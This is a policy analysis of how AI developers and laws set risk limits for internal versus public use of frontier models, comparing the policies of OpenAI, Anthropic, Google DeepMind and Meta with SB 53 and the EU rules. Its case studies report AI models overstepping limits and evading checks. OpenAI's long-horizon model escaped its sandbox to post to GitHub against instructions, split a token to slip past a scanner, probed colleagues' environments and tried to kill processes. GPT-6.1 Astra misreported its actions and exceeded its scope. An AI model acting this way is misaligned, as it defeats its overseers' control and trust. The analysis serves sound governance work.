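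The rule also depends on which abilities OpenAI tracks. In April 2025 these were biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI put sandbagging, undermining safeguards and autonomous replication in a separate group for further research, because they did not yet meet its criteria for tracking. A model would need these abilities to sabotage research or run unnoticed on the company's machines. The self-improvement category covers part of the danger, but a model could become very good at hiding sabotage without reaching a level at which OpenAI had promised to protect its own systems.

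OpenAI may have to apply the stricter rule for Critical models to its next model, Astra. In August 2026, the company warned that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). eWeek reported that month that OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework.

### OpenAI's three-stage review

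OpenAI's November 2026 policy statement requires a model to pass one safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before release. Each review covers the model and its safeguards. OpenAI relies on four kinds of protection: training the model to behave as intended, isolating it, blocking dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring it so that people can step in.

Isolation is strictest during research, and 日本時事新聞 reports three reasons. The models have not finished their safety training. Researchers sometimes run them on a larger scale than any customer would, as when OpenAI used 10,000 agents together in one mathematical project. Training also involves huge numbers of actions that nobody checks individually. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models try to break out of the research environment to test whether the isolation holds.

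OpenAI considers the move to internal use a major change in risk because the model can then act on the company's own systems. Before that move, staff test the model's alignment and its monitorability (how reliably a monitor can detect misbehaviour from the model's reasoning and actions). Some tests check for particular failures, such as getting round a security restriction. In others, staff replay employees' recorded coding sessions with the new model to see how it tends to behave.

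| Type of measure | For internal use | Added for release |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Alignment and monitorability, including replayed coding sessions | More alignment and safety tests, automated attacks on the safeguards, and outside testing of the most capable models |
| Blocking | Filters against cyberattacks and biological weapons, set up as they are for the public | Vetting of users who want the strongest cybersecurity and biology abilities |
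| Monitoring | All use with tools, with special attention to data leaving the company | Investigations across many accounts to find misuse, copying of the model and misalignment |

OpenAI also expects employees who use its coding tool to turn on a feature that checks for risky actions and sends them back to the user. Staff get the same filters against misuse as customers, which is more than the Preparedness Framework requires for High models.

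Release still requires more evidence, which makes sense because customers bring new tasks and some will try to misuse the model. But outside testing and the fuller set of alignment tests would also help before internal use, when the model first gets access to the company's code. The outside organisations now examining OpenAI from within could partly fill this gap. When the company releases a model, it publishes its test results in a document called a system card, but the public may never see comparable results for a model used only internally.

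OpenAI has considerable discretion in these reviews. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, "may" review the decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's leadership can reject the group's recommendations. The people who decide whether the evidence is good enough may therefore also want the model in use.

A requirement to monitor a model also doesn't ensure a quick response. 日本時事新聞 reports that when a model in training reached an outside chatbot on 20 September, the monitoring system detected it within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later. OpenAI stopped the job 2.5 hours later. Most of the delay came after a person was involved, so a system that can halt a model in 35 seconds would have saved little time unless staff had also decided faster.

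OpenAI's safety-case guidelines of September 2026 do not set a limit for internal use either. The company wants structured safety documentation before it continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines cover only this training, not internal or external deployment. They recommend cleaning up tasks that reward cheating, keeping records of the model's actions that nobody can alter, and stopping training if the model's awareness of being tested exceeds a set level. These measures should make a model safer before staff receive it, but the guidelines do not specify how strong the safety case for internal use must be.

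### OpenAI's framework for regulators

OpenAI has a second policy, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, for meeting its legal duties in California and the European Union. It covers externally deployed models, and it covers internally deployed ones "in some cases", but the internal coverage is only for risks that arise when a model circumvents oversight. An employee who used an internal model to build a weapon would seem to fall outside that scope, although other OpenAI policies might apply.

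Where the framework does apply to internal use, it appears to set the same standard as for release. If the remaining risk is within "acceptable levels", with a safety margin, OpenAI may approve the model for further development, internal use and deployment. If it is too high, OpenAI will not deploy the model without more safeguards. The company doesn't clearly commit to stopping internal use in that case, since it is unclear whether "deployed" includes use by its own staff.

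OpenAI reports that it estimates the severity and probability of harm from cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its account of how it accepts risk, however, describes three tiers of ability for each danger and gives no probabilities. The company may already have the figures needed to compare its risk with a numerical limit, but it has published neither the figures nor a limit.

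Tiers have another weakness for internal use, where OpenAI relies heavily on monitoring. A model in the second tier for loss of control can reliably evade many kinds of detection, including monitoring of its chain of thought, so it would weaken one of the main safeguards. In the third tier, monitoring can't reliably rule out that the model is evading human control. A sensible internal policy would add protection before a model reached the second tier. These tiers are the part of the framework that matters most for internal use, but they are also among the least settled. OpenAI describes them as exploratory, except where they concern AI self-improvement.

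For each model it accepts, OpenAI records why the risk is acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that reasoning might fail. This provision could be very useful if OpenAI applied it in detail. For internal use, the conditions could include a tenfold increase in runs or new permission to change training code. In the worked example, either could push the risk over the limit even if the model did not change.

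### Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta

Anthropic publishes its Risk Reports alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. Its August 2026 rating of "low" for misalignment risk covers internal and external use together, which suggests one standard for both. Anthropic later released a model with the same rating, so it evidently accepts that level of risk, whatever probability "low" stands for. However, its review for internal use is much shorter, so it requires less evidence there.

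Google DeepMind used to require a safety case only before external launches of models that reached its capability thresholds. In September 2025 it extended these reviews to large-scale internal deployment, but only for models that reach its thresholds for automating AI research. This fits the view that internal use is most dangerous when a model helps develop its successors. However, a model with dangerous biological abilities that falls below the AI research thresholds could face lighter requirements for internal use than for external launch.

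Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, lists internal deployment as one of five ways to deploy a model, along with limited, controlled, closed and open release. Before deploying a model, Meta assesses the risk that remains after safeguards, taking into account the planned kind of deployment. If a model would substantially contribute to a catastrophe that Meta has identified, the company commits to developing or deploying it only after putting safeguards in place and confirming that they work. As written, this commitment could restrict a model well before release.

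The two settings differ more clearly in what Meta discloses. It promises a public preparedness report for each closed or open release, covering test results, safeguards, and the reasons for the decision. For internal use, it will "regularly assess" the risk of catastrophe and, "as appropriate", send a summary to the relevant authorities. An authority that never receives a summary can't easily tell whether Meta did no assessment or thought it inappropriate to share a summary.

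Meta's preparedness reports will include risks observed during internal use, so some internal evidence should reach the public later. The reports might help outsiders judge the release, but they come too late for outsiders to question the decision to let staff use the model, because Meta has already taken that risk.

Meta's Chief AI Officer or its Director of Alignment and Risk can approve a deployment, ask for more tests or require more safeguards. The board provides oversight. Meta's thresholds depend on whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe, a phrase that could describe very different probabilities.

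### What companies told the Future of Life Institute

In December 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns to reduce risks from powerful technologies, published survey results for OpenAI, xAI, Z.ai, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One question asked what level of safety testing each company required before broad internal deployment. The options were:

- no formal requirements for managing risk;
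- a formal process with less stringent requirements than for external deployment, covering situational awareness, scheming, AI research and cyberattacks;
- a formal process with the same requirements as for external deployment, covering situational awareness, scheming and cyberattacks;
- the same risk management effort for internal and external deployment;
- another answer, which the company could describe.

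Leading developers had no common standard for internal use in 2025. OpenAI said it would require additional safeguards during development for any model that had reached, or that it expected to reach, the Critical level. It had no such model at the time and expected to update its framework before it had one. A second company said it had no formal requirements for internal deployment, and a third said it required the same effort for internal deployment as for public release.

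A company can also make "the same effort" in both cases and still accept more risk in one than in the other. In the invented example that introduced the idea of strictness, the risk before safeguards was 1 in 1,000 for internal use and 1 in 100 for public release. If the company's efforts cut both a hundredfold, the remaining risks would be 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000, so it would accept ten times as much risk from release. If a model were most dangerous inside the company, a company following the same policy would accept more risk from internal use. None of the options let companies say how much risk they would tolerate.

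The survey also asked whether outside testers had finished their work before broad internal deployment. One company said they had, one said they finished only afterwards, and one said that outside tests of situational awareness, scheming and cyberattack skills came first. In the July round, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025) had recorded one answer of "partial" and one of "after". So in each round, at least one developer gave its staff broad access before outsiders had finished testing the model.

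The final question in the 2025 survey covered the safeguards companies required for broad internal use. Some restricted helpful-only models to employees with a genuine research need, and at least one kept records of all internal use for 30 days or more. No company selected the options for analysing every internal interaction for abnormal activity, or for monitoring outputs live and altering suspicious ones. One respondent wrote that its safeguards depended on the product, the type of harm and the use. A year later, OpenAI reported monitoring all internal use in which a model has access to tools. That is progress, although both the survey and OpenAI's report rely on the companies' own accounts.

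### How evaluators scored the setting of a tolerance

In December 2025, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* scored twelve companies' safety policies against 65 criteria. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. All twelve scored below 25% for defining a risk tolerance, and many relied on undefined words such as "severe" or "acceptable".

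A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would score 54%, so companies could fix many of the weaknesses by copying a competitor's policy. Copying would help much less with risk tolerance, because no company had handled it well. The first developer to publish a clear limit would have to work out most of the details for itself.

The evaluators want companies to state an explicit tolerance so that outsiders can question the level of risk directly, instead of guessing it from the safeguards, and can see when a company weakens its standard. The evaluators found that some companies had made their commitments weaker or less specific without a clear explanation. Nobody can be sure what has changed when a company replaces one undefined phrase with another, but a change from "1 in 100,000" to "1 in 10,000" clearly means that it accepts ten times the risk.

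These scores measure what companies promise in writing. A company with a vague policy could be safer than one with a precise policy if it acts more carefully, and the evaluators acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. Their criteria come from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, whose lead author is also one of the evaluators, so they were partly marking companies against their own proposal. The exact percentages therefore deserve less weight, but this does little to weaken the finding that none of the twelve policies clearly defined a tolerance.

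The policies were also weak on measures against loss of control. Companies usually described research they hoped to do instead. Most companies lacked strong independent checks on their decisions. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors, who could tell the board when staff ignore a limit on internal use.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to publish a framework that describes how they manage catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use of their models. The law doesn't set a maximum acceptable probability of catastrophe, so each developer decides how much risk to accept.

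The statute requires more public disclosure for released models than for internal use. A developer must publish a report when it deploys a new frontier model, but it sends the state confidential summaries of its assessments of internal use. For internal use, the law gives a model circumventing oversight as one example of the risks a developer must address. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal models only for that risk, which looks like a narrower reading of the duty.

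A developer can face a fine of up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, the law is unclear about what counts as a violation. This uncertainty may discourage developers from making precise commitments. Suppose a developer's own records contain an estimate that its yearly risk is 1 in 5,000. The state has a strong case if the developer committed to keeping that risk below 1 in 20,000, but if it committed only to "acceptable" risk, it can argue that 1 in 5,000 was acceptable. Lawmakers could remove the advantage of vague commitments by requiring every developer to state a number, even if each developer chose its own.

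New York's RAISE Act will likewise require developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risk from internal use, but it doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. The two laws should make companies' procedures easier to compare, but the risks themselves won't be comparable unless companies also define the harm and the time period they are assessing and report their estimates.

The European Union's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, requires more on this point. Signatories must define their own criteria for accepting systemic risk, which OpenAI attempts to do with its tiers. A signatory can meet this requirement by describing levels of ability, without publishing a probability.

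It is disputed whether the EU's AI Act covers a model that a company uses only internally. The Act mainly regulates models placed on the EU market. One of its recitals, which help interpret the law, exempts a company's own model if the company uses it for purely internal processes that aren't essential to providing a product or service to others and don't affect people's rights. A developer could argue that this exemption covers a research model it never sells. A regulator could reply that the model is essential to the developer's products if it writes their code and produces their training data. The regulator's reading seems closer to how developers now work, but it would bring many internal tools under the Act, so a company that disagreed would have good reason to contest it.

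General laws may also apply to internal use. In November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face breach, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. He alleges that the company failed to secure and monitor its tests, creating a public nuisance and violating the state's Unfair Competition Law. He also claims the breach was one of 80 known incidents. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit appears to single it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified, and that it has made extensive efforts to address the problem.

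No court has ruled on these allegations yet. If Bonta wins, developers could be liable for careless internal testing even when they have published everything that SB 53 requires, which would give them a stronger reason to invest in safeguards. But a lawsuit usually follows an incident, so for the worst harms, a penalty would come too late to help the people who died. A court's finding that one company acted carelessly also would not establish what probability of catastrophe is too high for other companies.

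### The requirements side by side

| Developer or law | Internal use | Public release | Stated number |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Safeguards during development at the Critical level | Safeguards before deployment at the High level | None; risk must be "sufficiently minimized" |
| OpenAI, three-stage review (November 2026) | Safety review, alignment tests, filters and monitoring | A further review, more tests, and outside testing of the most capable models | None; OpenAI judges whether protections are sufficient |
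| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework | Covered in some cases, for risks from circumventing oversight | Remaining risk within acceptable levels | No probability; tiers of ability |
| Anthropic | Shorter review before wide use by staff | Fuller review | No probability in its rating of misalignment risk, "low" |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025) | Safety case for large-scale use at the thresholds for AI research | Safety case at all relevant thresholds | No probability; capability thresholds |
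| Meta, version 2 | Regular assessments, with summaries to authorities as appropriate | Assessment before deployment and a public report | No probability; whether the model would "substantially contribute" to a catastrophe |
| California, SB 53 | Published account of how the developer manages the risk; confidential summaries to the state | The same account, and a public report on each new model | No probability; harm starts at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage |
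| New York, RAISE Act | Account of how the developer assesses the risk | Account of how the developer assesses the risk | No probability |
| EU code of practice | Disputed for models that stay inside the company | Signatory defines and applies its own criteria for accepting risk | No required probability |

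## Compare recent decisions to use, restrict or withhold a model

Companies and laws rarely specify an acceptable probability of catastrophe, so a developer's decisions about particular models are the best evidence of how much risk it accepts. Four decisions from 2026 show how much an outsider can infer this way, and how a developer can restrict a model without abandoning it.

### What a decision implies about tolerance

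A developer that lets its staff use a model is willing to accept at least as much risk as it believes that use carries. If it cancels a release because of the risk, it is unwilling to accept as much risk as it believes the release would carry.

It is tempting to conclude that a company tolerates more risk internally if its staff use a model that it keeps from the public. Let *R* be the risk estimate and *T* the tolerance, with *i* for internal use and *p* for public release. The two decisions imply

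*R*ᵢ ≤ *T*ᵢ and *R*ₚ > *T*ₚ.

Using a model internally but withholding it from the public proves a higher tolerance for internal risk only if the internal risk is at least as large as the public risk. Suppose the company estimates a yearly risk of 2 in 100,000 from internal use and 20 in 100,000 after release. A single limit of 5 in 100,000 would explain both decisions. If the estimates were 20 in 100,000 internally and 8 in 100,000 after release, the company would have to tolerate a risk of at least 20 in 100,000 from its staff's use and less than 8 in 100,000 from the public's.

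The reasoning assumes separate risk limits for internal use and public release. If one limit covers both, internal use might have taken up too much of the allowed risk to permit a release. The reasoning also fails if the company withheld the model for commercial reasons or worried about different harms in the two settings.

### The four decisions

The table's facts about Claude Mythos Preview come from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), and those about Model 2 come from Axios. The facts about the long-horizon model, which OpenAI trained to work alone for long periods, come mainly from OpenAI. Mint's *OpenAI scraps release of new AI model over safety concerns*, a reprinted Wall Street Journal report, covers GPT-6.1 Astra.

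| Model | Use by staff | Use outside the company | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | Widespread from 24 February | Selected partners from 7 April, for cybersecurity only | It can find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself |
| Model 2 (Anthropic) | Heavy by August | None planned | It is one of many exploratory versions |
| Long-horizon model (OpenAI) | Limited use by May, then withdrawn; limited access restored several weeks before 20 July | Unreleased in July | It behaved in unwanted ways that tests had missed |
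| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | Internal testing; later use unreported | October launch cancelled on 28 September | It was less honest about its actions and exceeded what users had authorised |

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview because of what outsiders might do with it. It gave access to partners that maintain important software, under terms that allow them to use the model only for cybersecurity. Anthropic also applied filters against help with chemical and biological weapons. Its own staff could use the model much more broadly. According to Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), they used it for research, model training, security and work on safeguards, sometimes without frequent human involvement. The company relied on alignment tests, monitoring and security controls to keep this internal use safe.

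A lower estimate of internal risk explains the difference well. Anthropic's staff are a much smaller group than the public and easier to vet, so the model's hacking skill should lead to fewer attacks. The company could reach the same decision by applying one risk tolerance to both groups.

The decision is also weak evidence of how much catastrophic risk Anthropic would accept. The company says its Responsible Scaling Policy, which covers catastrophic risk, did not require it to withhold the model. In that policy, "catastrophic" refers to harms such as existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems. A wave of hacking could justify withholding a model without being nearly that severe. Anthropic also judged that the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would stay low if it released the model to everyone.

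However, Anthropic required less evidence before internal use than before release to partners. Before making the model widely available to staff, it held its first 24-hour alignment review, mainly to check that the model would not damage internal systems. The partner release came six weeks later, after much fuller testing. By then Anthropic had found errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes. It did not think these errors posed significant safety risks with this model, but the evidence behind the first approval was probably weaker than it had seemed.

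Anthropic seems more likely to have withheld its most capable model for safety than for commercial advantage, because it gave up general sales of the model and published a detailed safety reason for doing so. But its documents can't rule out that it also had a commercial motive, such as keeping a useful research tool from its competitors.

### Model 2

Anthropic uses Model 2 heavily but does not sell it. It told Axios that it routinely trains and evaluates exploratory versions that it does not intend to release, and that Model 2 is one of them. If so, Anthropic did not withhold the model because it was too dangerous to sell, and the decision does not show how much public risk the company would accept.

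The size of the improvement fits this explanation. Staff noticed that Model 2 was better at many internal tasks, but the gain was smaller than that from Claude Opus 4.6 to Mythos earlier in the year. A company has less reason to launch a model that is only modestly better than the last one, but it still has a commercial reason to use it internally. An analyst known as ChrisGPT told Axios that if competitors slowed down and Anthropic did not, Anthropic would most likely be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people).

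Anthropic's heavy use of its models shows that it accepts a misalignment risk it calls "low". It gives the same rating to the models it offers to customers, so a "low" rating does not by itself prevent a release. This is weak evidence against Anthropic tolerating more misalignment risk in internal use than in public release, because "low" could cover a wide range of risk.

A model that the company never plans to release may get only the shorter internal review, not the fuller one that precedes a release. In that case, the internal review has to do more than check whether the model is safe enough for staff to use for a few weeks before other checks follow.

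### OpenAI's long-horizon model

OpenAI's long-horizon model is the clearest of the four cases because staff had access, lost it and got it back. In one test, staff told the model to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the benchmark's instructions called for a submission to GitHub, a public site. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox, then posted the results to GitHub. Earlier models had given up when they met such obstacles.

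In another case, the model tried to fetch other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a scanner blocked it for using a login token, the model split the token in two and rejoined the pieces while its program ran, so that the scanner would not recognise the token. Each step could look harmless by itself, so a monitor checking only single actions could miss the plan.

OpenAI withdrew the model, trained it to remember instructions better over long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. The simplest reading is that the risk exceeded OpenAI's internal tolerance with the old safeguards but not with the new ones. If so, the tolerance lies between the two risk estimates, but OpenAI published neither. OpenAI may also have withdrawn the model because an assistant that ignores instructions is less useful.

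OpenAI accepted some failures in its new safeguards. When it replayed earlier situations, the safeguards missed some misaligned actions, all of which it judged to be low in severity. In one, the model connected to other computing environments without a good reason and tried unsuccessfully to enter some that belonged to other employees. In another, it issued a command to kill every process it could in its own environment. No safeguard stopped the command, which timed out before it took effect. OpenAI reported no serious circumvention of its safeguards in the weeks after staff regained access.

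OpenAI quickly closed the GitHub submission, but competitors had already seen the method, and several later record-setting entries cite it. The method, a faster way to train a small language model, hurt nobody, but a company that had leaked something dangerous would have been equally unable to take it back.

OpenAI had not released this model, so there is no release decision to compare with the internal one. The case shows that OpenAI has some limit on internal use and will slow its own work to stay within it, but it does not show whether that limit is looser than the one for release.

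### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because it did worse than its predecessor at being honest with users about what it had done and at staying within scope. It pressed on with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Journal that there was a trade-off between staying within scope and avoiding "laziness", on which the model had improved.

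Neither Mint nor CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* reports whether staff kept using GPT-6.1 Astra after the cancellation. OpenAI had recently paused training on its most capable models after an agent got past its internet restrictions, but it said GPT-6.1 Astra was not among them. OpenAI says staff used the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, for weeks before its launch, so they may well have been using its successor too.

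This missing fact matters because both faults are more dangerous when a model has privileged access. A misreported edit may lose a customer a day's work, but a misreported safety test may lead a researcher to approve an unsafe successor. If OpenAI still lets GPT-6.1 Astra change its research code, the internal risk from misalignment could be at least as high as the public risk. The cancellation would then be good evidence that OpenAI accepts more risk internally than in a public release. If the model runs only in isolated tests, the same risk tolerance could explain both decisions.

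OpenAI's standard for internal use may be looser. Jain told CBS News that the company has an "extremely high bar" before it releases models to users, and did not mention one for staff. *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, a LessWrong page, interprets OpenAI's published strategy as reserving the right to keep using models it knows to be misaligned, limiting them to trusted users and constrained environments and using them for safety research. The writer thinks this seems risky but might be feasible. This is one reader's interpretation, however, and the constraints would also lower the estimated risk of internal use.

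The cancellation may not have hurt OpenAI much. The next day, Wheatley (2026) reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol delivers Astra-like performance at a dramatically lower price* on a cheaper product that could partly fill the gap. But OpenAI gave up an autumn launch of a more capable model, and announced this a day before its annual developer conference, where it has often introduced new products. Commercial reasons may have made the decision easier, but there is no direct evidence that they caused it.

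### What withholding a model leaves in place

Withholding a model from the public mainly reduces misuse by people outside the company. Suppose a released model would add 6 in 100,000 to the yearly risk of catastrophe through misuse by customers, and 3 in 100,000 through its privileged access inside the company. If the company cancels the release but changes nothing else, the added risk falls from 9 in 100,000 to 3 in 100,000, all of it from the model's internal access.

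Because Mythos Preview was not generally available, Anthropic's assessment left out the risk pathways that depend on external use. The company still had to assess the six that run through its own research, code and computers. The model had no permission to manage access controls, but it had the opportunity to take most of the actions those pathways require. Anthropic concluded that the limits on the model's access were not enough to rule out any of the six.

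Cancelling a release can increase the internal risk if staff then use the model for longer or more heavily than they otherwise would have. Delaney and colleagues note that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for about six months before release. At a constant rate of use, that creates about four times as much exposure as Mythos Preview's first six weeks. If a company never releases a model, internal use can continue indefinitely unless someone sets an end date.

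### Choices between full use and none

A developer whose risk estimate exceeds its limit can restrict internal use instead of stopping it. The worked example set the limit for internal use at a yearly catastrophe risk of 5 in 100,000. Suppose a new model with full access would complete 10 million runs a year and take a seriously harmful action in 5 of them. If each such action had a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming a catastrophe, the yearly risk would be 50 in 100,000, ten times the limit.

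The table applies one restriction at a time to this invented model. "Severity" here means how likely a harmful action is to become a catastrophe.

| Restriction | What it reduces | Risk over a year, in 100,000 | What should reopen the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half as many staff | Exposure | 25 if runs also halve; 50 if they don't | The remaining staff start more runs |
| No access to weights or training code, making harmful actions ten times less likely to become catastrophes | Severity | 5 | Someone grants an exception, or the model gets round the block |
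| Only tasks that account for a fifth of the harmful actions | Exposure, and sometimes severity | 10 | Staff want to use the model for other tasks |
| Use for five weeks only | Exposure | About 5 | The five weeks end |
| A two-week trial at a tenth of the normal rate | Exposure | About 0.2 | A stopping condition occurs, or the trial ends |

Giving the model to fewer staff works best against misuse, because fewer people can then do harm with it. It may not reduce the risk from misalignment if the remaining staff each start more copies. The developer should therefore limit the number of runs as well as the number of users. Transformer reports that over six months OpenAI increased a hundredfold the share of its computing power used to write internal AI code. An approval that specified only which employees could use a model would not have limited such growth.

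Delaney and colleagues recommend that developers report how many people have each level of access, along with the model's permissions and uses. A reviewer who sees these figures regularly can tell when "limited" access has become ordinary access.

Removing privileges is more dependable than cutting the number of runs because it helps against a flaw that all runs share. But the developer has to remove the privileges that matter, since a model that can't manage access controls may still be able to sabotage research, as the Mythos Preview case showed. The developer should also have staff try to get round the block, because the long-horizon model found a way out that OpenAI had overlooked.

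Limiting a model to narrower tasks can keep people involved where mistakes would matter most. Anthropic would consider serious harm very unlikely if models couldn't reliably do complex technical work and people closely reviewed everything the models did. It would be more concerned if models routinely carried out major technical work with little oversight. A developer could therefore start by letting a new model suggest changes to research code, for example, while requiring a person to check and apply each one.

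A time limit forces the company to make a new decision, instead of letting use continue because nobody has objected. In the example, five weeks of full use would take up nearly the whole year's allowance, so the company could not extend that use without adding other safeguards. A time limit doesn't reduce the risk on any given day, so it is weak protection against a model that could do irreversible harm on its first day.

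A trial limits exposure while the developer gathers evidence. Before it begins, the developer should write down the conditions for ending it, such as the model evading a restriction, using a credential nobody gave it, or lying about what it has done. The developer should also stop the trial if the monitoring fails or misses a staged attack, even if the model has done nothing wrong, because a clean record is no longer reliable.

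When a session meets one of the trial's stopping conditions, a reviewer who does not depend on the model's work should decide whether it resumes. OpenAI's monitor can pause a session, but the user may then let it continue. That is a sensible way to handle false alarms, but a user with a task to finish may be too willing to dismiss a real warning.

If a trial goes well, the developer can widen access one step at a time, perhaps adding staff first and privileges later. Changing both at once would make it harder to tell what caused a new problem. Changes to safeguards need the same care. OpenAI deliberately made its new monitoring conservative and has since adjusted it to interrupt staff less often. Before each adjustment like this, a developer could replay the incidents that led it to restrict the model, and keep the stricter setting if the looser one misses any serious action.
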